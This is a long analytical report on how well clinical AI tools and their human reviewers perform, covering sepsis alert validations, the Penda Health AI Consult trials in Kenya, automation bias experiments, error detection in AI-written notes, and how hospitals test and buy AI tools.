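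The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. In the first hour of care, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the sensitivity at Michigan falls to about 42%. Doctors may recognise many of them without an alert, but a hospital that expects the model to cover every patient should know about this gap.

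Ideally, the researchers would have run both versions silently, but they could not because the hospitals "were dependent on these models for clinical care". Michigan, one of those hospitals, kept using the first version for its alerts for years after its own researchers had reported an AUROC of 0.63, then switched to the second. Because the new alerts were live, some may have prompted orders that help to define sepsis, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch.

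Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston, did run the second version silently. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 stays there in two ways. The first analysis, like most validations, gave each stay a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for each correct one.

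That method overstates the model's performance because it doesn't count false alarms earlier in the stays of patients who later develop sepsis, and because patients without sepsis often go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. So the researchers also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

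Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare their staff, as the four-site validation recommends. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could mute a later correct one. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, which probably hurt the model's results. The four-site validation, which used retrained models, found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when it scored individual predictions over a 12-hour period. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting on.

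Published tests cover few hospitals. TechTarget describes a review by Northwell Health, a New York health system, of outside validations of Epic's tools for predicting sepsis, deterioration and readmission. The review found 22 studies up to August 2025, covering 34 sites.

### Did patients do better?

How well a model ranks patients does not determine whether using it helps them. In 2021, Epic said that its model had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Readers can't judge that figure without knowing what the researchers compared.

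Hospitals often compare the periods before and after they switch on an alert. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 1,000 patients with sepsis in the year before, and 150 of them die. The next year, the alert prompts doctors to test more people. They again diagnose 1,000 serious cases, and 150 of those patients die. They also diagnose 250 milder cases that they would previously have missed, and 5 of those patients die. The death rate among diagnosed patients falls from 15% to 12.4%, even though the alert has not saved anyone.

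Counting deaths among all patients would avoid that problem, but other things also change from one year to the next, including staffing, training and the patients themselves. A before-and-after study can't easily separate the alert's effect from the effects of these changes, which can happen quickly. In the COVID-19 figures, the share of patients setting off alerts more than doubled in six weeks. A before-and-after study is more convincing when several hospitals switch on the alert at different times, or when similar hospitals without it show no improvement.

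TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has better evidence than most sepsis alerts. Adams and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of about 19%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

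This was a prospective cohort study, which means it followed groups of patients as the alerts happened and didn't assign them to different care. The system was running for everyone, and the study compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with those whose alerts didn't. Clinicians may respond faster on a well-staffed ward, or to patients whose sepsis is obvious and easier to treat. Statistical adjustment can account for such differences only if the records capture them. The study is good evidence that patients whose alerts got a prompt response did better, but it can't show how many would have died if the hospitals had never installed TREWS.

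A trial published in 2022 removed most of these differences by assigning patients at random. Tarabichi and colleagues let emergency doctors and pharmacists see warnings from Epic's first model for one group of patients but not the other. The first group got antibiotics sooner. The trial was small and took place at one hospital, but it suggests that even a weak model can help when someone, such as a pharmacist, has the job of acting on its alerts.

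### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what clinicians enter in the patient record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can leave the decision unchanged.

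Penda was confident in the tool partly because an internal audit of 100 cases with an earlier version found no unsafe advice. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been about 3%. Independent physicians later reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the second version and rated the advice in 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two reviews covered different versions and different kinds of cases, so their results are not directly comparable.

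*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a preprint by Penda and OpenAI, reported the first large study. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult and ran it for the rest without showing them its output. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had access then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and OpenAI featured both figures in its announcement.

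Because clinicians were randomly assigned, the tool probably caused the difference in ratings. But the physicians rating the visits saw only the notes, and prompting clinicians to write down more can improve a note without improving the care. Two physicians rating the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

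| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Errors in rated notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without; no significant difference |
| Other results | 3.8% of patients not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without; no significant difference | Better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans |
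| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and comparison with colleagues | No added incentives |
| Main funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The two studies' findings are more alike than their main results suggest. Both found better notes, and neither found a clear benefit for patients. Anyone who read only the preprint's headline figures could easily have expected patients to recover better. Publicity for the trial also emphasized process. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, doesn't mention the main outcome.

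The trial does not rule out a benefit to patients. Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult in the raw figures, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, its odds were 23% lower, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The busiest clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

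Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the defect "on any other day". Her account is good evidence that the tool can help with a serious diagnosis, but a single case can't show how often it helps or how often it misses one.

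Clinicians also have reason to be cautious about AI Consult's green ticks. In the preprint, physician raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's final verdict on treatment was red, and in 34% of those where it was green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46% and 21%. For the choice of tests, the error rate did not clearly differ by colour. Disagreements among the raters make these percentages uncertain, but by their standard, a clinician who took a green tick as approval of the treatment would often have been wrong.

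The effect also depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. At the start of Penda's rollout, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. After Penda fixed delays in the software, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. In the later trial, the independent physicians rated 92% of the 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of those cases and partly in another 57%. The physicians thought the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice was justified in 28% of cases.

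## Whether human reviewers catch what the tools miss

Clinicians in Kenya could overrule AI Consult, and people who sell or regulate medical AI often point to that kind of human control when someone questions a tool's accuracy. Abridge, for example, leaves the last check of each note to the clinician. In their audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues say the usual reassurance is that "a clinician signs every note". How much that signature protects patients depends on how many errors clinicians notice and whether the tool makes them more or less likely to notice.

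Automation bias can lead clinicians to accept wrong advice, or to relax because no alarm has sounded. Researchers have run many experiments on wrong advice but very few on false reassurance, even though false reassurance is the risk an oversight tool adds.

### Accepting wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, including lab results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

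Each participant assessed two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of the six, the model was reasonably accurate. In the other three, the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray each prediction was based on. With the biased models, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

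| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. Without heatmaps, nearly four cases with the accurate model would be needed to make up for one with a biased model. The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by an estimated 2.3 points, but the plausible range ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may not have helped.

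That result is awkward for regulators. As Malcom and Smith note in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, FDA guidance calls for AI models to explain their logic so that clinicians can review it, and US device law regulates some software less strictly if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Jabbour told them that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap that highlights the bones is a clear warning only to someone who already suspects the model is using the patient's age.

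Experience offers some protection against a tool's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

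Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

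Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those whose recommendations were altered in three cases, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases would have fallen by about 28 points. Unlike Jabbour and colleagues' trial, this one can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none, because every physician had access to AI advice.

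Less experienced clinicians may benefit most from good AI advice and also be the most likely to be misled by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from LLMs helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists removed much of the benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that trainees and non-specialists more often agree with incorrect AI output.

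Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

### From written cases to real patients

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to practice. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of the altered cases in Pakistan, and most hospitals would hope to buy a more accurate tool. Participants also couldn't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose a bad suggestion.

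Other differences could make reviewers perform worse in practice than in the experiments. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and knew someone would score their answers. Dratsch and colleagues built trust with only ten correct suggestions, whereas a clinician might see hundreds before the first serious mistake. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead competent people, but they can't show how often this will happen in a hospital.

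*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that looked for signs of physicians adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did hardly better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The diagnoses, tests and treatments they recorded did not differ significantly either. These results suggest that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale. However, the researchers did not plant any wrong advice, and a physician who accepted one bad suggestion in fifty would barely change the overall pattern of the notes.

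### Finding errors in AI-written text

Reviewing a draft note differs from making a diagnosis because the clinician was usually at the consultation and can remember some of it, which should make some errors easy to catch. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues audited produced notes of telephone consultations that recorded a physical examination. Any doctor who read that line would know it was false. The researchers verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 draft notes, but they did not test how many failures a clinician would have corrected before signing.

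Planted errors give a better idea of what reviewers miss. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted.

| Errors planted in the report | Average errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

The radiologists raised few false alarms but probably missed a good share of the errors in the worst reports. The averages aren't exact catch rates, since a radiologist might log an error that the researchers hadn't planted. The radiologists also knew that finding errors was their job, unlike a doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic. They judged 71% of the unsupported statements they logged to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter.

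Missing facts seem harder for reviewers to catch. In the *CARE* experiment, three clinicians compared AI-written medical summaries with their sources and marked important content that the summaries had left out. Without help from the software, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions on a list compiled by GPT-5. One clinician found 70% and another only 20%. The clinicians spent about 11 minutes on each document, probably far longer than most doctors can give to a routine note.

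Studies of AI scribes in daily use usually can't measure what share of errors physicians catch. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. Their ratings can include only the errors they noticed. The study also used the vendor's figures on how much of each note physicians edited, but those also leave out errors the physicians didn't notice.

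### When no alarm sounds

A detector that marks three sentences in a note may lead the reader to assume that the others are correct. The effect on safety depends on four quantities. Let h be the share of errors that reviewers catch without the tool, s the tool's sensitivity, a the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct, and u the share of unflagged errors that they still catch. With the tool,

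share of errors caught = s × a + (1 − s) × u

This is an improvement only if it is greater than h, which means

u > (h − s × a) ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose a tool flags 37% of errors, about the rate at which Fox and colleagues' best prompt flagged notes with a missing fact, and reviewers correct 90% of the errors it flags. If they would have caught half of all errors by themselves, they catch more with the tool as long as they still find 27% of the unflagged ones. If they would have caught 80% by themselves, they have to find about 74% of the unflagged ones, so careful reviewers can relax very little before they do worse with the tool than without it.

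There is little evidence on how much reviewers relax, but the *CARE* experiment randomly assigned whether the clinician saw the software's flags in each of 75 reviews. The flags covered 56.7% of the omissions. The paper's headline result is a rise in "assisted coverage" from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this measure counts every flagged omission as found, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Clinicians who saw the flags marked 60.3% of the omissions themselves, compared with 50.4% without flags, and the difference could be due to chance.

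That 60.3% includes both flagged and unflagged omissions. Clinicians marked about 67% of the omissions the software had flagged and 51% of those it had not. The second rate is almost the same as their catch rate without the software, so they don't seem to have become less careful when using it. They also edited 58% of the unsupported sentences the software had not flagged, slightly more than the 51% of flagged ones they edited.

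This is encouraging, but all three clinicians were co-authors of the paper and had been told to search for missing content. A doctor who has used a detector for a year without noticing a problem may behave differently. The studies of AI Consult found many errors where the tool had shown a green tick, but they did not establish whether the ticks had made clinicians less careful. To test that, researchers could plant errors in notes, give only some reviewers a detector with a known miss rate, and compare how many of the unflagged errors each group finds.

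### When most alarms are wrong

Staff can also trust a tool too little. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms, including correct ones, after too many false ones. The burden of alerts can be so heavy that nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts, but we can't tell from the pause how many correct alerts the nurses had been ignoring.

The monitor with 95% sensitivity raises 590 flags, of which only 95 are correct. If staff tire of it and open only half the flags, with no way of telling which are correct, they will find about 48 of the 100 errors. In practice, the monitor then does no better than one with 48% sensitivity whose flags staff always read. No benchmark of the software would show this drop.

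In *CARE*, the software flagged about 25 source sentences per document as possible omissions. By GPT-5's labels, which may have been too strict, fewer than one in five of these flags was correct. Clinicians marked only about half of the flagged sentences, but this doesn't prove fatigue, because rejecting a false alarm is the right response. By the same labels, the clinicians' own marks were correct even less often than the software's flags.

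A hospital can have software check alarms before a person sees them, rather than raise the alarm threshold and miss more errors. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) tested this on 1,000 hospital reports. The number needing human review fell from 192 to 88 when steps were added to extract the relevant text and filter out false positives. The share of alarms that were correct more than doubled, with no measured drop in error detection. But real errors are rare in such reports, so the test could easily have missed a small drop.

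### Helping reviewers stay attentive

Human review can work well with the right support. AI Consult reduced the errors that physicians found in clinicians' notes, and Jabbour and colleagues' participants did better with the accurate model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding a heatmap raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

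The neurosurgeons began without AI, so they could form their own view before seeing a prediction. This might protect against automation bias, because a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis has a reason to question an AI that gives a different one. The study can't confirm this, since no group saw the AI's prediction first, and a second look at a scan might help even without AI. Forming an independent judgement also takes time, and much of the appeal of an AI scribe is that the doctor no longer has to write the note.

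Linked evidence has more direct support. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants who saw web search results were better at detecting an LLM's false statements. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research suggesting that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Linking each sentence of an AI-written note to the matching part of the transcript would help reviewers in a similar way to search results. It would probably be more useful than a heatmap, because the reader could check whether a claim is true instead of guessing what the model was doing. Links can't reveal missing facts, so the tool would also need to list the facts in the transcript that the note leaves out.

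Vendors may not want to make errors easier to find. Participants in *Catch Me if You Search* rated the LLM lower once they learned that its answers were inaccurate, which the paper calls a dilemma for developers. An AI scribe that makes its errors easy to find could lose customers to one whose errors are harder to notice.

Hospitals can also plant occasional errors in the drafts that clinicians review, to measure how many their own staff catch. Reviewers might stay more alert if they knew that any draft could contain a test. Evidence is lacking that this practice works for AI-written notes over months of use. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the New York health system plans a randomised trial of its AI drafting tool, to measure note quality and the time clinicians spend on notes. Researchers could plant a few errors in such a trial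 and count how many are still there after clinicians sign the notes, as long as someone removes those errors before anyone uses the notes to treat a patient.

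## What buyers check before and after purchase

A hospital can find out most directly whether a tool works for its patients and staff by testing it on its own cases. The American Hospital Association, a trade body, asks about such tests in its yearly survey on information technology. The published answers cover predictive models, which estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, a fall or a missed appointment. Many of these models monitor patients, so the survey is useful evidence about that kind of oversight tool. There is much less evidence on how hospitals test AI scribes, and apparently none on how they choose the monitors that check the scribes.

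### How many hospitals test predictive models

Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed answers from more than 2,400 hospitals to the 2023 survey. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65% of the hospitals used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, such as more false alarms for some groups of patients than for others.

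Federal health officials later published higher figures from the same survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated at least a few of them for accuracy in 2023, and 82% in 2024. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives another set of figures for 2024.

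| Analysis | Survey year | Accuracy, most or all models | Accuracy, at least a few | Bias, most or all models | Bias, at least a few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 2023 | 61% | not given | 44% | not given |
| Chang and colleagues | 2023 | 63% | 80% | 44% | 73% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2024 | 71% | 82% | 57% | 74% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | 66% | not given | 53% | not given |

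Most of the gap between the 61% and the 82% comes from what each team counted, rather than from growth in testing. Hospitals report in the survey what share of their models they have evaluated, from "all" to "none". Nong and colleagues seem to have counted only hospitals that had evaluated most or all of them, since their figures almost match the federal ones for that standard. By that standard, accuracy testing rose only from 63% to 71% between 2023 and 2024.

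Everson and colleagues' figure for 2024 is probably lower because they included hospitals whose predictive models run only outside the electronic patient record, and these hospitals apparently test less. Others tend to drop the qualifier "most or all" when they repeat the numbers. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* states that 70.7% of adopting hospitals assessed accuracy, which is probably the figure for most or all models.

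In 2024, 15% of hospitals with predictive models did not know whether anyone had evaluated the models for accuracy, and only about 3% said nobody had. The "don't know" answers may be more worrying. The survey goes to the hospital's chief executive, who is supposed to pass it to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether a model was tested, any test results are unlikely to be guiding how staff use it.

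Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match all hospitals on features such as size and ownership, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that answered because they were proud of their AI programme.

Generative AI had spread quickly by the later survey wave, in 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used it and 73% used AI scribes. The paper calls the 77% more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure, 32%, counted only tools integrated into the patient record. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%.

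A change in survey wording can also create an apparent decline. The share of hospitals with predictive models in the patient record appears to have fallen from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, but so many hospitals are unlikely to have removed them. The 2024 question included apps that staff open from the record, while the 2025 survey had a separate question about AI that was not integrated. The two analyses also treated "don't know" answers differently. The 2025 paper gives no figures on local testing, so the latest published figures date from when fewer than a third of hospitals had generative AI in their records.

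### Differences between hospitals

Hospitals with more money and larger organisations behind them test more. Chang and colleagues' figures show that the gap grew between 2023 and 2024.

| | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Tested most or all models for accuracy, 2023 | Tested most or all models for accuracy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% |
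| Urban | 81% | 65% | 75% |
| Rural | 56% | 57% | 60% |
| Epic record system | 90% | 69% | 80% |
| Other record system | 50% | 53% | 52% |

Independent hospitals tested no more in 2024 than in 2023, and those that used predictive models were less likely to have tested them than hospitals in larger systems. But independent hospitals were also much less likely to use models at all. Multiplying the figures suggests that about 22% of all independent hospitals had models but had not tested most of them, or did not know whether they had, compared with about 21% of hospitals in larger systems. Patients are therefore about as likely to encounter a largely untested set of models in either kind of hospital.

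Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that used models from their record-system vendor. Staff who can build a model can usually test one. Nearly four in five hospitals with predictive models used some from their record-system vendor, and 24% used only those. The high rate of testing among Epic's customers is consistent with this finding, because many of them also build their own models. In 2024, 56% of Epic hospitals with predictive AI did so, compared with 38% of those on other systems. Nong, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, warned that "off the shelf" products may be designed for patients very different from those at a small rural hospital, so testing may be most needed at the hospitals least able to do it.

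The hospitals that evaluated their predictive models most thoroughly were not the quickest to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues looked at whether hospitals tested most of their predictive models for accuracy, tested them for bias, and monitored them after launch. In 2024, 61% of the hospitals that did only one of these were already using generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year. Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals were able to adopt the technology but wanted stronger evidence first. The survey can't confirm their motives, but it does suggest that early use by other hospitals is weak evidence that anyone has tested a product carefully.

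### What "evaluated" can mean

The survey asks whether a hospital has evaluated its models "using data from your hospital or health system". Strictly, a hospital that has only looked at a vendor's fact sheet should answer "no", but a busy respondent might still answer "yes". *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes checks a buyer can make, from watching a vendor's demonstration to writing its own clinical scenarios or running a test deployment on site. A hospital could answer "yes" after a vendor ran the model on twenty of its records, or after a silent trial on twenty thousand.

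The words "or health system" also mean that if a company with twelve hospitals tests a sepsis alert at its largest one, the other eleven can truthfully report a local evaluation without having tried the alert on their own patients.

A "yes" also doesn't mean that the tool did well or that anyone acted on the result. Michigan could have answered "yes" while still using a sepsis model its own researchers had found to be weak.

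Respondents may also be judging their own work. In 2024, 55% of hospitals with predictive AI named a senior executive, such as the chief information officer, among those accountable for evaluating it, and such an executive often fills in the survey. Hospitals more often named committees on predictive models (66%) and department leaders (60%). Three-quarters named more than one person or group, which could mean that there are several layers of checking or that each assumes another is doing it. *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, welcomes the high rate of evaluation but notes "variation in depth".

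The wording is even looser for generative AI. The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) gives "sensitivity or specificity" as examples of accuracy for predictive models, but "usefulness of generated text" for generative AI. A doctor may find a note useful even though it records an examination that never happened. If most hospitals answer that they have evaluated their AI scribes for accuracy, they may mean only that their doctors find the notes useful.

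### How buyers choose AI scribes

A buyer may test tools and still approve ones that make errors. In Canada, Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes for healthcare providers to choose from. According to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, every scribe had at least one problem in the two simulated consultations held as part of the evaluation. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details.

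These results hardly affected the outcome. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that note accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score and a presence in Ontario for up to 30%. A vendor could therefore score zero for accuracy and still get 96 points out of 100. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) adds that 11 of the approved vendors supplied no third-party audit reports or security certification, and that five did not submit the required privacy and security risk assessments. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), physicians who use AI scribes argue that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified information was a bigger problem than the invented statements.

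According to CP24 (2026), the minister responsible for procurement replied that humans are still part of the process. But the auditor had also found that the scribes were not required to make users confirm they had checked each note. A fairer objection is that the test is out of date. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and that such products change quickly. Two consultations are also too few to rank 20 vendors reliably, but they were enough to show that errors were common. The buyer could have responded by running a larger test or giving accuracy more weight.

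Some health systems test AI scribes more carefully but don't make errors a main measure. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes how McLeod, a nonacademic US health system, chose a scribe in stages, using trials in real clinics to limit the vendor's influence. The chief medical informatics officer led a team that included medical, nursing and IT leaders, physicians who championed the project, and the directors of revenue integrity, patient satisfaction and marketing. The team measured how efficiently doctors wrote notes, how satisfied doctors and patients were, and the financial return. A scribe could do well on all four measures while regularly inventing small details.

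After purchase, the vendor may also supply the method that buyers use to evaluate the product. Fierce Healthcare's *Sharp HealthCare, MaineHealth, other large systems share ROI impact from Abridge* describes a method that Abridge developed for its customers to measure their return on investment. Using it, MaineHealth found that clinicians spent 23% less time in notes per visit, and Sharp HealthCare found a 3.5 to 6% rise in a standard measure of the work that doctors record for each visit. These are reasonable things for a hospital to want to know, and early customers had validated the database queries behind the method.

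But none of these figures would get worse if the detector missed half of the unsupported claims. A clinician who signed notes without reading them would even look unusually efficient. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that average quality could be good even when there were serious errors and a lot of checking work.

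A purchasing panel can include the relevant experts and still be unable to judge the evidence. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* followed groups of hospitals in England as they bought AI for chest diagnosis. Their panels included radiologists, radiographers and specialists in imaging systems and data governance, but some members lacked confidence in their knowledge of AI and their ability to distinguish between suppliers.

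### Peers, contracts and monitors

A committee that can't judge the technical evidence may look at what other hospitals have bought, as is common in other technology purchases. *A Comprehensive Guide to Selecting and (Potentially) Replacing PACS* describes a radiology department's leaders choosing a system to store scans. Before seeing any demonstrations, they narrowed the market to ten vendors by talking informally to peers and reading ratings from KLAS, a healthcare technology research firm. *Avoiding “shiny objects” and heeding “red flags”* warns that the amount of information from peers, vendors and consultants can obscure a product's limitations. Nobody seems to have measured how often a peer's recommendation replaces evidence when hospitals buy AI.

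Peers can tell a buyer whether the installation went smoothly, whether the vendor answers the phone and whether the alarms annoy nurses. But they don't know how many errors the monitor misses unless they have counted them. If 300 hospitals buy a monitor because others did, their purchases provide no more evidence about how many errors it misses than the first purchase did.

There is even less evidence on contracts. The hospital association's 2026 questionnaire has no question on whether vendors let customers test their products or publish the results, and there appear to be no reliable figures elsewhere. Published studies of commercial tools show that some institutions can do both, but not how many others had contracts that prevented it, because those hospitals would have published no studies. A ban on publication would do the most harm to small hospitals, which depend on results from larger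 ones.

There also seem to be no data on how many hospitals or companies buy monitors for AI, or what they check before buying. The 2025 hospital survey listed 16 uses of AI, from sepsis prediction to billing codes, but not checking another AI system's output. The 2026 questionnaire doesn't list it either, although a hospital could write it in under "other". One reason may be that a monitor often comes as part of another product. A hospital that buys Abridge's scribe also gets Abridge's detector, so the committee may never consider the detector separately.

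### Why hospitals test so little

*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, summarises the reasons Nong and colleagues suggested for the lack of testing. Testing costs money, brings no financial reward and requires technical skills that many hospitals lack. Hospitals may also underestimate the potential harm or believe that nobody requires them to test. The survey supports the point about harm, since hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test than those that used them for billing.

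Checking the random sample of 565 unflagged outputs described earlier would take about 47 hours at five minutes each. A large health system can easily spare the time, but a rural hospital with a handful of doctors may not be able to.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure an alert's accuracy precisely. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays a year, 40 of them with sepsis, and its alert catches 24 of the 40. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. Even after a full year of checking, the hospital could not tell a poor alert from a fairly good one. Ten such hospitals could narrow the range to about 55% to 65% by pooling their results, but the alert could still work badly at one of them without the average showing it.

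Healthcare providers have therefore argued that the maker should do more of the checking. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups told the FDA that the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument has considerable merit because the maker can see inside the model, knows when it changes and can run one large test for every customer. If a thousand hospitals each spent 47 hours on the same check, they would use 47,000 hours of staff time, and many would still lack the access needed to explain their results.

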